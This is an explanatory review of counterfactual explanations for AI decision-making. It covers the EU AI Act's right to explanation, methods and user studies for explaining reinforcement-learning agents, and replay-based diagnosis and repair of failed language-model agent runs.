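Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that an organization bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must then explain, clearly and meaningfully, what part the AI system played in reaching the decision and what the decision's main elements were. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

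Article 86 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, but it may have little practical effect before December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the summer's amendments postponed only obligations in Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. However, the rule that classifies the relevant systems as high-risk is in Chapter III, and it applies from December 2, 2027, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A person who asks for an explanation today can argue that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of uses, Annex III. The organization can reply that no system on the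 list is legally high-risk yet, and its argument is stronger because of the exemption for older systems.

A sepsis adviser would probably fall outside Article 86 even after 2027. The health-related uses in Annex III include deciding eligibility for public healthcare, pricing health insurance and sorting emergency patients by urgency, but not recommending treatment. AI in medical devices comes under a different annex, which Article 86 does not mention. A clinician's power to override a listed system would not change its high-risk status. Kowalski (2026) reports in *AI Act* that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

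For a system that Article 86 does cover, such as emergency triage, a counterfactual over past actions would probably not be enough. "You would have recovered if the nurse had seen you an hour earlier" explains the outcome, but Article 86 requires an explanation of the decision. A patient would need to know what the AI recommended, whether the nurse relied on it and which facts affected the decision. A counterfactual over the inputs, such as "With a recorded temperature one degree higher, the system would have ranked you as urgent", comes closer. In a February 2025 ruling on the EU's data protection law, the Court of Justice accepted that telling a person how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough.

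Asking how the nurse would have responded to a different AI ranking would address the AI's role more directly. If she would have put the patient first had the AI done so, the AI's ranking was decisive. That claim would need evidence about how this nurse treats the AI's rankings, and the organization would have to explain it in plain language.

A counterfactual over past actions could be more useful in a later dispute. The European consumer organization BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions. The Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) notes that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation. Claimants usually have to show that the decision caused the harm, and a counterfactual replay addresses that question. A court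 would then have to decide how much weight to give a probability that depends on an untestable causal model.

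## Driving and game-playing agents: whether the explanations help people

Tsirtsis and colleagues replayed the decisions of therapists and intensive-care doctors, who never saw the resulting explanations. Evidence on whether such explanations help people comes mainly from experiments with simulated cars and video games, in which researchers show people explanations of a learned policy and then test their understanding. More than 550 people have taken part, in tasks ranging from predicting an agent's next move to working out how it could have avoided a crash. An explanation that helped with one task sometimes did not help with another.

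### Several ways to avoid one crash

*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) starts from a failure, such as a self-driving car hitting another vehicle, and searches for changes to the agent's last few actions that would have prevented it. A failure can be anything a program can recognize in a state, so a user who dislikes speeding can define speeding as a failure. The method returns several alternatives where it can, because one passenger might prefer to slow down and another to change lanes.

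ACTER runs in a simulator that can repeat an episode with the same chance events, so it doesn't have to assume a causal model. Each candidate sequence must pass one test: with the recorded chance events, it must avoid the failure. The search then scores the candidates that pass on four properties:

- Proximity is how far the new actions are from the recorded ones, for example in liters of water.
- Sparsity is how many actions differ. For discrete actions, such as changing lanes, this amounts to the same thing as proximity.
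- Certainty is how often the sequence also avoids the failure when the simulator draws fresh chance events.
- Recency is how far back the changes lie, because people who imagine a different outcome tend to undo recent events. In a window of five steps, changing the last action adds 1/15 to the score and changing the first adds 5/15. (The published formula omits this weighting, but the reported scores make sense only with it.)

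The pass-or-fail test is a counterfactual prediction, and the certainty score is an interventional one. Using them together addresses an objection to the medical replays, which is that their advice could depend on unforeseeable luck. If changing lanes avoided this crash only because a car in the next lane happened to brake, the certainty score will be low. However, the simulated cars move independently of the agent, whereas real drivers would react to it.

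The four goals conflict, and ACTER keeps them separate rather than merging them into one score. Suppose one alternative changes a single action and works in 60 percent of fresh replays, a second changes two actions and works in 90 percent, and a third changes two and works in 70 percent. If they are otherwise equal, ACTER drops the third because the second changes as many actions and works more often. It shows the user the other two, since the first changes fewer actions and the second works more often.

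An evolutionary algorithm called NSGA-II carries out the search:

1. It makes a starting population by randomly altering the recorded sequence.
2. It produces new candidates by recombining existing ones and making random changes.
3. It pools old and new candidates and sorts them into layers. The top layer holds those that no other candidate beats, the next holds those that only the top layer beats, and so on.
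4. It fills the next population from the top layer down. If only part of a layer fits, it keeps the candidates whose scores are least like those of their neighbors, which preserves variety.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for a set number of generations.

Unlike the exact search under a change budget in the therapy case, this one can miss the best answer. On the simulated highway, the agent has five possible actions and the window covers five steps, which gives 3,125 sequences. Only 181 of them change two actions or fewer. ACTER, with 50 candidates and five generations, examines at most about 300. Trying every small change would therefore have cost less, and would have shown which crashes no small change could prevent. (The paper writes *k* for the length of the window, which is not the change budget.)

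Gajcin and Dusparic tested ACTER on 247 highway crashes and on 62 runs of a farming simulator in which a tomato plant died. They compared it with five simpler methods, each of which picks one important action, such as the one the agent was least sure of, and tries random replacements for it.

| | Highway, ACTER | Highway, simpler methods | Farm, ACTER | Farm, simpler methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
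| Failures for which it found an alternative | 89% | 15–53% | 100% | 0–92% |
| Alternatives per solved failure | 2.36 | 1.23–1.72 | 2.04 | at most 1 |
| Share of actions changed | 30% | 20% | 42% | 10% |
| Certainty | 0.85 | 0.61–0.76 | 0 | 0 |

Part of ACTER's advantage comes from the fact that it can change more than one action. The zeros for certainty on the farm are probably an error. They would mean that no alternative worked in different weather, but the plants often died because the agent harvested too late, and harvesting sooner should help in most weather. The paper's text also describes ACTER's alternatives as the most robust in both environments.

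### Sixty people and nine crashes

For the user study, Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 60 people online and divided them into two groups. Both groups studied ten highway crashes. One group saw ACTER's full explanation, which identified an earlier action to change and gave a better one. The other was told only which action to change. Participants then saw new crashes without explanations and had to find the action to change and a replacement that would have prevented the crash. A display error spoiled one of the ten test questions.

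The group with full explanations found the right action in 42.59 percent of cases and corrected the crash in 17.03 percent, compared with 42.22 and 18.5 percent for the other group. These percentages are consistent with two groups of 30 people, which would mean 115 correct answers out of 270 compared with 114 for finding the right action, and 46 compared with 50 for correcting the crash.

Participants nevertheless rated the full explanations as more useful, more detailed and more actionable, and said they were more confident that they understood the agent. Gajcin and Dusparic call this worrying, because false confidence could lead people to rely on a system they don't understand. These results are tentative, because none of the eight one-sided tests on the ratings would be significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The smallest *p*-value was 0.0085, for detail, and the *p*-value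 for confidence was 0.034.

The study also doesn't show whether ACTER helps at all, because both groups learned from it which action mattered and nobody took the test without an explanation. Only one sequence of actions would have avoided each test crash, so the study could not detect a benefit from offering several. Participants also had to apply lessons from ten crashes to new ones, which is harder than using an explanation of the crash they are being asked about.

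### Watching the action not taken

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, also used a highway simulator, but to help people work out what an agent prefers. Their method, COViz, shows a short video in which two cars separate from the same starting point. One is the agent's actual car. The other, drawn as a red outline, takes the agent's second-best action and then follows the agent's policy for the next few steps. The program selects the moments from 200 simulated drives where the two futures end up furthest apart in value, according to the agent's estimates.

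The method shows what the agent avoided but not why. The second-best action may not be the one a viewer was wondering about, and the agent can often undo a single deviation. When Amitai and colleagues tried another way of selecting moments, the two cars' paths were almost identical because the agent steered straight back.

The experiments used three agents trained with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the rightmost lane. Participants watched four scenarios for each agent and judged which of two rewards mattered more to it. Besides COViz, the experiments tested reward bars, which chart how much of each reward the agent expects from an action. Each participant saw one kind of explanation in the first experiment and all three in the second.

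| Share of correct answers | Experiment 1 (115 people) | Experiment 2 (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving video without explanation | 0.31 | not tested |
| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| COViz and reward bars together | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The paper gives no effect sizes, but they can be calculated from its test statistics. In the first experiment, a randomly chosen participant who had both explanations would outscore one who had only COViz about 81 percent of the time, and one who had only the bars about 76 percent of the time (counting ties as half).

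The evidence for COViz by itself is much weaker. Amitai and colleagues report a significant gain over the plain driving video only when COViz was combined with reward bars. The score of 0.42 is unimpressive, because guessing between two possible answers would give 0.5. They describe both single explanations as better than random, which could be right only if participants had more than two options. Reward bars also require an agent built with separate rewards, so the combination is not available for most existing policies.

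*Know your Trajectory* (2025) uses a similar comparison to explain success. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, every alternative that departed from the selected run took longer. An older selection method picked a run that some alternatives improved on, and the paper calls the resulting explanation confusing or incorrect. But those faster alternatives are true and useful information about the agent. Someone who sees only runs that no alternative improves on will get too favorable an impression of the agent.

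### Changing what the agent saw

Other methods explain a choice by finding a situation in which the same policy would have chosen differently. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning backtracking. It traces a different action back to different earlier conditions, whereas Pearl's procedure overrides the action and leaves the earlier conditions unchanged. A backtracking explanation can show what an agent responds to, but not whether the other action would have turned out better.

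*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) generates counterfactual screens for agents that play Atari games. One neural network compresses the game screen and learns to discard anything that would reveal the agent's action. Another rebuilds the screen from the compressed version and a set of action probabilities. If someone changes those probabilities, the rebuilt screen should change only in the parts that affect the agent's choice of action.

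The explanations were tested on 60 people at Oregon State University, with two agents that played Space Invaders about equally well. One was flawed because it could not see its own ship. Participants watched both agents play and guessed which was flawed, then studied ten explanations for each agent and answered again. Half saw the altered screens. The other half saw real frames from earlier games, chosen as the most similar ones in which the agent had acted differently.

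| Participants who | Altered screens (30 people) | Real frames (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flawed agent before the explanations | 17 | 19 |
| Found it afterward | 27 | 14 |
| Also named the flaw afterward | 18 | 5 |

Real frames probably did harm because they often differed from the original in many irrelevant ways, such as extra enemies. The result for altered screens is impressive, but Olson and colleagues adjusted one setting for the flawed agent so that the changes were easy to see. A user who did not know which agent was flawed would not have known to do this. Participants also saw a chart that tallied their earlier answers, and some said it influenced them heavily.

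The altered screens were also mostly wrong about what the agents would do. When Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, applied the method to the same two agents and fed the altered screens back to them, the agents chose the intended action only 17 or 18 percent of the time. The lack of motion may have lowered this figure, because the agents take in four successive frames and the test repeated one altered frame four times. The explanations were thus unfaithful as individual claims about what an agent would do, but the pattern across them could still expose the flaw. They moved the normal agent's ship but never the flawed agent's, which correctly showed that the flawed agent ignored its ship.

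Huber and colleagues developed a simpler method. It groups game screens by the action the agent takes in them, then trains a network to translate a screen from one group to another, as other networks turn pictures of horses into pictures of zebras. The training favors screens that look realistic, seem to belong to the target group and can be translated back to the original. The agents chose the intended action for 46 to 70 percent of these screens, a clear improvement, but at the low end more than half of the explanations are still false.

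In their experiment, 81 people studied three Pacman agents, one trained to chase blue ghosts, one to eat power pills and one to stay alive. For each agent, participants saw five screens and chose the objects they thought were most important to its play. The average score out of three was 0.8 without explanations, 1.18 with the method from Olson and colleagues, and 1.65 with the new method. The rank correlation for the new method compared with no explanation was 0.477, so a randomly chosen participant with the new explanations would outscore one without any about 74 percent of the time.

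Uneven exclusions may have inflated this gain. Each group started with 30 people, and Huber and colleagues removed some of them, including those who never looked at an explanation. That rule could not apply to the group without explanations, which lost nobody. The group with the new method lost seven people, who may have been its least careful participants.

In a second task, participants chose which agent should play on their behalf to score points or to survive. Neither kind of explanation helped. Huber and colleagues suggest that this choice also requires knowing the game well enough to judge which strategy suits which goal. In Pacman, for example, an aggressive agent can outscore a longer-surviving one by eating blue ghosts, but people often assume that the agent that survives longest will score most.

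### Staying within reach

A network that generates screens can produce situations that could never occur in the game. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) avoids this by considering only altered states that the agent can reach from the current one. It searches a tree of possible action sequences for a state in which the policy chooses the action the user asked about. The search favors sequences that are short, that the policy would be likely to follow, and that reliably lead to the desired choice despite chance events. The resulting explanation shows what would have to happen next for the agent to act differently, but not what went wrong earlier.

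RACCER was tested against GANterfactual-RL in a small grid world where an agent must line up with a dragon and shoot it, with trees and walls in the way. RACCER found an explanation for 75 percent of requests, while GANterfactual-RL always produced one. All of RACCER's explanations were realistic and led the agent to choose the intended action. For GANterfactual-RL, 76 percent were realistic and 58 percent led to the intended action. The comparison favors RACCER because it discards any state that fails the test, while GANterfactual-RL was designed for images. Most of the requests RACCER couldn't answer were for actions that a well-trained agent would never take.

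In the user study, 121 people saw explanations from one of the two methods and then predicted what the agent would do in new states. Those who saw RACCER's explanations were right 76.19 percent of the time, compared with 70.94 percent for those who saw the other method's (*p* = 0.0185). When they had to choose the agent that suited a given preference, the scores were 53 and 59 percent, which are close to the 50 percent expected from guessing and not significantly different from each other. The study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show whether either method was better than no explanation.

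*Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same grid world to test "even if" explanations, which describe changes that would not have altered the agent's choice. It, too, compares versions of an explanation with one another.

Gajcin and colleagues later compared four methods on a more realistic problem, moving bikes between five docking stations in a simulation of New York's bike-sharing program. The simulated system is self-adaptive, meaning it adjusts its own behavior as conditions change. Two of the methods, RACCER-Advance and RACCER-Rewind, replace RACCER's tree search with the evolutionary algorithm from ACTER. RACCER-Advance searches future actions, and RACCER-Rewind searches past ones. All four methods found an explanation for 99 of the 100 decisions tested.

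| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible explanations | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of features changed | 69% | 31% | 57% | 59% |
| Seconds per explanation | under 0.001 | 191 | 35 | 71 |

GANterfactual-RL also needed more than half a day of training, after which it produced explanations immediately. Its implausible explanations included states that broke basic rules, such as a station holding more bikes than it has room for. Even a plausible explanation is hard to take in if it changes 57 percent of 38 features. Each method returned only one explanation per decision, so none offered the choice between alternatives that ACTER was built to provide. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the explanations are useful to people.

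### Changing the policy

COUNTERPOL, from Deshmukh and colleagues, finds the smallest change to the whole policy that would give it a target average reward. If the target is below the current average, the change may reveal which behaviors the current performance depends on.

The method is closely related to ordinary training. If the target *R* is above the policy's current average reward *J*, the gap is *R* − *J*, and the only way to close it is to raise *J*. COUNTERPOL then maximizes

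*J* − (penalty for moving away from the comparison policy).

Trust-region methods, a standard family of training algorithms, improve a policy in the same way. The explanation is therefore the policy produced by training until the target is reached. Because the method regularly resets the comparison policy to the current one, the result may not be the closest policy to the original that reaches the target.

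COUNTERPOL outputs a second neural network, which is as hard to read as the first. Somebody still has to find the situations in which the two policies differ and describe the pattern. The method also cannot explain a particular crash, because a policy with better average performance may still crash in that episode. Deshmukh and colleagues tested in five simulated environments whether the method reaches its targets while staying close to the original policy. Their experiments do not show whether a person can learn anything from comparing the two policies.

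### A robot that could not make coffee

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, design explanations for people who cannot retrain an agent but can rearrange its surroundings. Many agents learn a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Singh and colleagues train a second model on the same experience in reverse, so that it predicts the earlier state from the later state and the action. Given an action the user wanted, the reverse model generates a picture of how the world should have looked beforehand.

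They tested it on 70 people who watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee in four scenarios. In each one, the experimenters had moved, blocked or removed an object. Participants had to name the object and what had happened to it, with 16 possible combinations. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 people also saw the reverse model's pictures.

People who saw the pictures answered correctly 64.86 percent of the time, compared with 26.52 percent for the others, an odds ratio of 5.12. They took about as long to answer and reported less mental effort. The overall odds ratio was calculated as if each person's four answers were independent, but the difference was also significant within each scenario.

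The task made this large effect likely. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained each robot in a single unchanging kitchen, so the pictures showed roughly how that kitchen had looked before anyone changed it. Participants could find the answer by comparing two pictures, without understanding much about the policy. In a varied environment, the reverse model would have to pick out the one difference, among many, that affected the robot's behavior. The study also did not test whether participants could get the robot to succeed by rearranging the kitchen, which is the method's intended practical benefit.

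### When performance and opinion disagree

ACTER was not the only method for which people's ratings differed from their results:

| Explanation | Performance | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Real frames, in the study by Olson and colleagues | Fewer people found the flawed agent than before | Everyone said the explanations were useful |
| COViz alone, second experiment | Lowest score of the three | 57% ranked it first |
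| COViz with reward bars, second experiment | Highest score | 53% ranked it last |
| GANterfactual-RL | About twice the score of people without explanations | No more satisfied than people without explanations |
| RACCER | Slightly better predictions than with GANterfactual-RL | More useful and complete, but no more trustworthy |
| Reverse world model | Much better at finding the cause | More satisfied and more trusting |

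Better explanations can require more work, which may be why people liked some of them less. One participant in the COViz study called the combination too confusing, though it always came last, so tiredness may also have contributed. Some people in the Pacman study complained about visual flaws in the altered screens. A higher rating is not always a good sign, even where opinion and performance agree, because the participants who came to trust the coffee robots more had only seen them fail.

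Satisfaction ratings therefore cannot replace a test of what people can do. *BXRL* recommends comparing different kinds of explanations through user studies with objective measures of success. Work on single decisions still often relies on participants' opinions. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), for example, 167 people rated explanations of classifiers for qualities such as accuracy and satisfaction.

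Computed scores are not a safe substitute either. Most search methods assume that people want the smallest change, but *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that the explanations 20 people preferred matched the closest ones in only 63.81 percent of cases. A model of individual preferences, based on a second study of 41 people facing realistic credit applications, predicted their choices with 84.37 percent accuracy. These were single decisions, so the figures may not apply to sequences, but the results support ACTER's approach of offering several alternatives for the user to choose from.

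None of the experiments with learned policies recruited experts in a high-stakes field. Participants came from online panels or, for Space Invaders, from a university and the surrounding community. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that ACTER may be more useful to people who know reinforcement learning and want to debug a policy. Doctors would instead have domain knowledge, which Pacman players seemed to lack when they had to choose between agents. The clinical psychologist in the therapy case had domain knowledge, but she only gave an opinion on one recommendation, and no task measured whether it helped her.

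## Language-model agents: replaying a run with one step changed

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a database or a shop's refund system. The model receives a text containing its instructions and a record of the run so far, and generates the next action. A surrounding program carries out the action and adds the result to the text. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished. The model is the policy, and one run is an episode. The state is the text and the condition of the outside systems, and an action can be any text the model can generate.

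Most of the earlier methods don't work for language-model agents. As with the intensive-care measurements, states almost never repeat, which rules out dynamic programming, and there is no fixed list of actions to search. But the policy is a program, so anyone who can run it can stop at a step, change that step and let the agent continue, which nobody can do with a patient. The conclusions we can draw from the second run depend on how it handles randomness.

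### Re-running and replaying

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and a part of the program called the sampler picks one at random. Outside systems can add chance events of their own, such as a tool that occasionally fails. Researchers run agents again in three ways:

| | Before the changed step | After the changed step |
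|---|---|---|
| Full re-run | New chance events | New chance events |
| Replay of the recorded beginning | As recorded | New chance events |
| Counterfactual replay | As recorded | The same chance events as in the record |

A full re-run can succeed by luck, so an engineer who changes something, re-runs the whole task and sees a different result can't tell whether the change was responsible. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 failed runs from three systems in which several agents work together on web tasks. They logged every model and tool response so that they could replay a run from the log up to a chosen point, then continue with live responses. The original failure recurred in 68 percent of full re-runs and in 81 percent of runs that replayed the recorded beginning.

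*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) introduced counterfactual replay for language models. Its sampler picks each token with the Gumbel-max formula from the sepsis case. To replay a text under a different prompt, the method computes the new probabilities and reuses the old random numbers. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) showed how to replay a text when the original random numbers were not saved, by drawing random numbers that could have produced it.

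The formula is only an assumption about patients, but it can be true of a language model because the developer decides how the sampler works. A different sampler, such as one that divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the tokens and draws a single point, would produce each text just as often but give different counterfactuals. An answer can therefore describe the program correctly and still depend on a programming detail unrelated to the task.

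### Hiding from a bear, facing a lion

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) argues that replaying tokens often misleads because the same token can mean different things in different situations. In the paper's example, an agent in a text adventure meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, which is to hide. If the scene is changed to a lion in the jungle, option 2 is to face the lion. Token replay favors "2" because the agent wrote "2" before, so it predicts reckless behavior from an agent that had been careful.

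Invented probabilities show how large the error can be:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear: what it means | Face the bear | Hide (chosen) | Run away |
| Bear: probability | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Lion: what it means | Something cautious | Face the lion | Something cautious |
| Lion: ordinary probability | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Lion: token replay | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lion: replay of the meaning | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

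Option 2 is the only one that became more likely, so by counterfactual stability the token replay is certain to pick it. Pona and colleagues instead reason about what the action meant, in three steps:

1. Classify the recorded action by its meaning, here "cautious", and infer the noise behind that meaning rather than behind the token.
2. Apply this noise to the new situation to predict the meaning of the action there.
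3. Divide the probability of each meaning among the actions that have it, in proportion to how likely the model is to choose them in the new situation.

In the example, the probability of a cautious action is 0.6 with the bear and 0.5 with the lion. If the meaning follows the Gumbel-max model, an agent that was cautious with the bear would be cautious with the lion with probability 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83. Options 1 and 3 share this probability in the ratio 3 to 2. The method only needs samples of the model's output, so it also works with models whose internals are inaccessible. However, it needs many samples, and somebody has to choose the categories of meaning. A user can supply a trained classifier, or a second language model can propose the categories.

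Pona and colleagues tested the method on small models, the largest being GPT-2 XL from 2019. In one test they altered the model's internal activity so that it wrote biographies of women instead of men, and replayed 250 biographies. The most likely profession changed in 4 percent of cases with their method and in 40 percent with token replay. In another test they replaced the last token of an online comment and let the model continue. The most likely emotion changed in 2 percent of cases with GPT-2 XL and 5 percent with Llama 3.2 1B, compared with 32 and 37 percent for token replay. The method's advantage was smaller when a language model chose the categories. With Llama, the category then changed in 41 percent of cases, compared with 67 percent for token replay. For choices like the one with the lion, Pona and colleagues give only individual scenes from a set of text adventures.

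A method scores higher here for keeping the meaning the same, which this method does by design. No true counterfactual was available for comparison, and sometimes the meaning would in fact have changed. If a model turns surgeons into nurses whenever it writes about women, a replay that holds the profession fixed would hide the bias that an auditor was looking for. The token replay is also right in a narrow sense, because the same program with the same random numbers would have written "2". Replaying the meaning is more useful for describing an agent's tendencies, but the description depends on a causal model that the researcher has chosen, as with the labeling of states in the epidemic case.

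### A network operator asks for something else

A replay needs only text if the agent only writes, but it must also include the outside world's response if the agent acts. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) study an agent that configures a mobile-phone base station. An operator types a request, such as a test with eight users at a certain data rate. The agent turns it into settings, the network returns measurements of speed and delay, and the agent writes a report. The operator then wants to know what the report would have contained if the request had been different.

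The replay reuses the language model's stored random numbers to produce the settings and later to write the report. Replaying tokens is less risky here than in the adventure game because the settings follow a fixed format. Nobody stored the wireless network's chance events, such as the radio conditions, so a neural network infers conditions that could explain the recorded measurements. A simulator then runs the new settings under those conditions.

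Farzaneh and colleagues compared this with two kinds of re-run on 100 test cases. The "real" network was a detailed simulation, so they could compute the true counterfactual by repeating each case with the same random seed. The replay used a simplified simulator.

| | Counterfactual replay | Re-run on the "real" network | Re-run in the simplified simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in speed | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
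| Average error in delay | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Report closest to the true one | 92% | 8% | 0% |

GPT-4 judged which report was closest to the true answer. The replay did best even though one rival had access to the network itself, so for this question, knowing the conditions of the episode mattered more than having an accurate simulator. The re-runs were at a disadvantage because they drew new conditions, while the true answer kept the old ones. An operator deciding what to request tomorrow would be better served by a re-run, because tomorrow's conditions will also be new.

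The inferred conditions are uncertain, so a single replay can be wrong. Farzaneh and colleagues therefore draw several replays and return a set of reports, using a calibration step to decide how large the set must be. They measure a report's quality by the probability the model assigns to its wording. Three thresholds control the set: the minimum quality a report needs to enter, how different it must be from the reports already there, and the quality the best report must reach before sampling stops. A set fails if a language model judges that none of its reports is close enough to the true one.

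Suppose the operator accepts a failure rate of 20 percent. The method tries many combinations of thresholds on 150 cases with known true answers and counts the failures of each. A combination with a true failure rate of 20 percent would fail on 30 cases on average. It would fail on 28 or fewer 39 percent of the time by luck, so 28 failures is weak evidence that the true rate is below 20 percent. It would fail on 20 or fewer only about 2 percent of the time. The method keeps the combinations whose low counts are hard to explain by luck, and it applies a stricter standard when it has tried more combinations. From those it keeps, it picks one that gives small sets without much wasted sampling. If none qualifies, it returns no set.

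In the tests, the failure rate stayed close to the chosen limit, while drawing a fixed number of reports either missed the limit or produced more reports than necessary. The guarantee covers the average over requests like those used for calibration, so it doesn't establish how reliable the set is for any one request. It also requires 150 true counterfactuals. No real network can repeat the same minute of radio interference with different settings, so an operator would have to calibrate on a simulation, and the guarantee would then apply to the simulation.

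### Which step decided the failure

A failed agent run can contain dozens of steps, and engineers want to know which one to fix. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark for this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, in which a language model reads the transcript of a failed run and names the responsible agent and the decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) report in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that early methods chose the same step as the benchmark's label in 25.5 percent of cases on one part of the benchmark and 8.8 percent on the other.

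Higher scores on such tests may not mean much. In the data that Naagarajan and Streif examined, always choosing the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time. They then replayed simulated customer-service runs to look for decisive steps, defining a decisive step as the agent's first change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the required result. Only 66 of 596 failures had one. In most of the others, the agent had stopped while it could still have reached the goal.

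Another approach is to resample a step, let the agent continue from there, and see whether the outcome changes. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that this can make an irrelevant step look important. Suppose a failed run has three steps and only the second matters, with the agent choosing badly there half the time. Resampling the second step fixes the failure half the time. Resampling the first does too, because the agent then makes the second choice again, while resampling the third never helps. The paper therefore blames the latest step at which resampling still makes a clear difference. Shah tested this rule only on small artificial models with a known answer.

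In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) gave 13 language models the transcripts of 62 failed runs in a simulated online shop. For each run, the model had to name one step to change and a replacement action. The researchers restored the shop to its state just before that step, carried out the replacement, and let the original agent continue five times. As a placebo, they did the same with the agent's own action. A diagnosis's score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the placebo.

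Grok 4.7 scored highest, with 51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, with 32.3. No difference between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model. The placebo was necessary because restarting at a random step with the agent's own action led to success 27.7 percent of the time, even though Canale and Soulis had selected failures that the agent tended to repeat.

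In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because its final email was missing or incomplete. The models proposed different repairs:

| Replacement | Models | Successes with the replacement | Successes with the placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different email at step 43 | 9 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Looking up one order at step 34 | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Looking up another order at step 34 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
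| A different refund at step 42 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

In the last row, the placebo, which repeated the agent's own refund, led to success three times out of five, presumably because the agent then wrote a new email. The proposed change to the refund turned those successes into failures. The first two rows show that a failure can have more than one useful repair. Canale and Soulis therefore say that their score measures effective intervention, which need not be the root cause. An agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40 can be corrected at either step.

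Forcing the use of the last step, which did well against human labels, did badly here, cutting GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 45.2 to 28.1. The results come from one simulated shop and small agents, and a single agent produced 41 of the 62 failures, so they are weak evidence of how well models would diagnose failures elsewhere.

Luan and colleagues repaired 20.2 percent of failed runs by replaying the recorded beginning and then making a single targeted change. Up to three full re-runs repaired at most 6.9 percent. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) turned 42.7 percent of failed runs into successes with a minimal change to a single step, though they sometimes predicted the outcome of the changed run instead of running it. The tasks differ too much to compare these rates. Canale and Soulis note that earlier replay methods, including these two, did not report a placebo at the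 same step, so some of the repaired runs may have succeeded by chance on a second try.

### Saving what would have worked

Repairing a finished run is of little use unless the agent does better next time. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) tests most directly whether it does. When an agent's action fails on a practice task, the CounterMem method tries up to four small changes to the action, each from a copy of the same starting state. If one does better, the method stores the original action, the improved one, the results of both and the conditions under which the correction applies.

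Suppose a request is for people aged at least 18, but the agent writes a database query for ages above 18. CounterMem tries "18 or above" on the same database, gets the correct result, and stores the correction along with the condition that the request must include the boundary value. On a later task, the agent drafts an action, and the method then retrieves up to three matching records. A small network trained by reinforcement learning selects one or none of them to show the agent, while the language model stays unchanged.

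Pu and colleagues tested this on 12 benchmarks in mathematics, programming, databases and logic, with tasks that they had not used to build the memory. With the model gpt-oss-120b, success rose on all 12 for both of the agent designs they tried, by 12.6 percentage points on average. They also ran a second model on four of the six subject areas and included a control that spends its extra computing on more attempts instead of memory. Averaging their scores over the four areas gives:

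| Agent design and model | No added memory | Extra attempts | CounterMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, gpt-oss-120b | 39.0 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Reflexion, gpt-oss-120b | 47.8 | 42.4 | 56.0 |
| ReAct, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 43.0 | 40.5 | 56.0 |
| Reflexion, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 51.5 | 55.7 | 71.9 |

(ReAct agents alternate between acting and reading the result. Reflexion agents also write notes on their earlier attempts.)

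Both testing the alternatives and storing them mattered. With gpt-oss-120b and ReAct, storing untested suggestions raised the average by 5.2 points and testing alternatives without storing them raised it by 7.1, compared with 18.5 for the full method. This is good evidence that an agent learns more from tested counterfactuals than from plausible guesses about what went wrong.

The size of the gain is less certain. The control with extra attempts scored lower than the plain agent in three of the four rows. This is odd, and suggests that either the control chose badly among its attempts or the scores are noisy. Other kinds of memory beat CounterMem in 5 of the 16 combinations of agent, model and subject.

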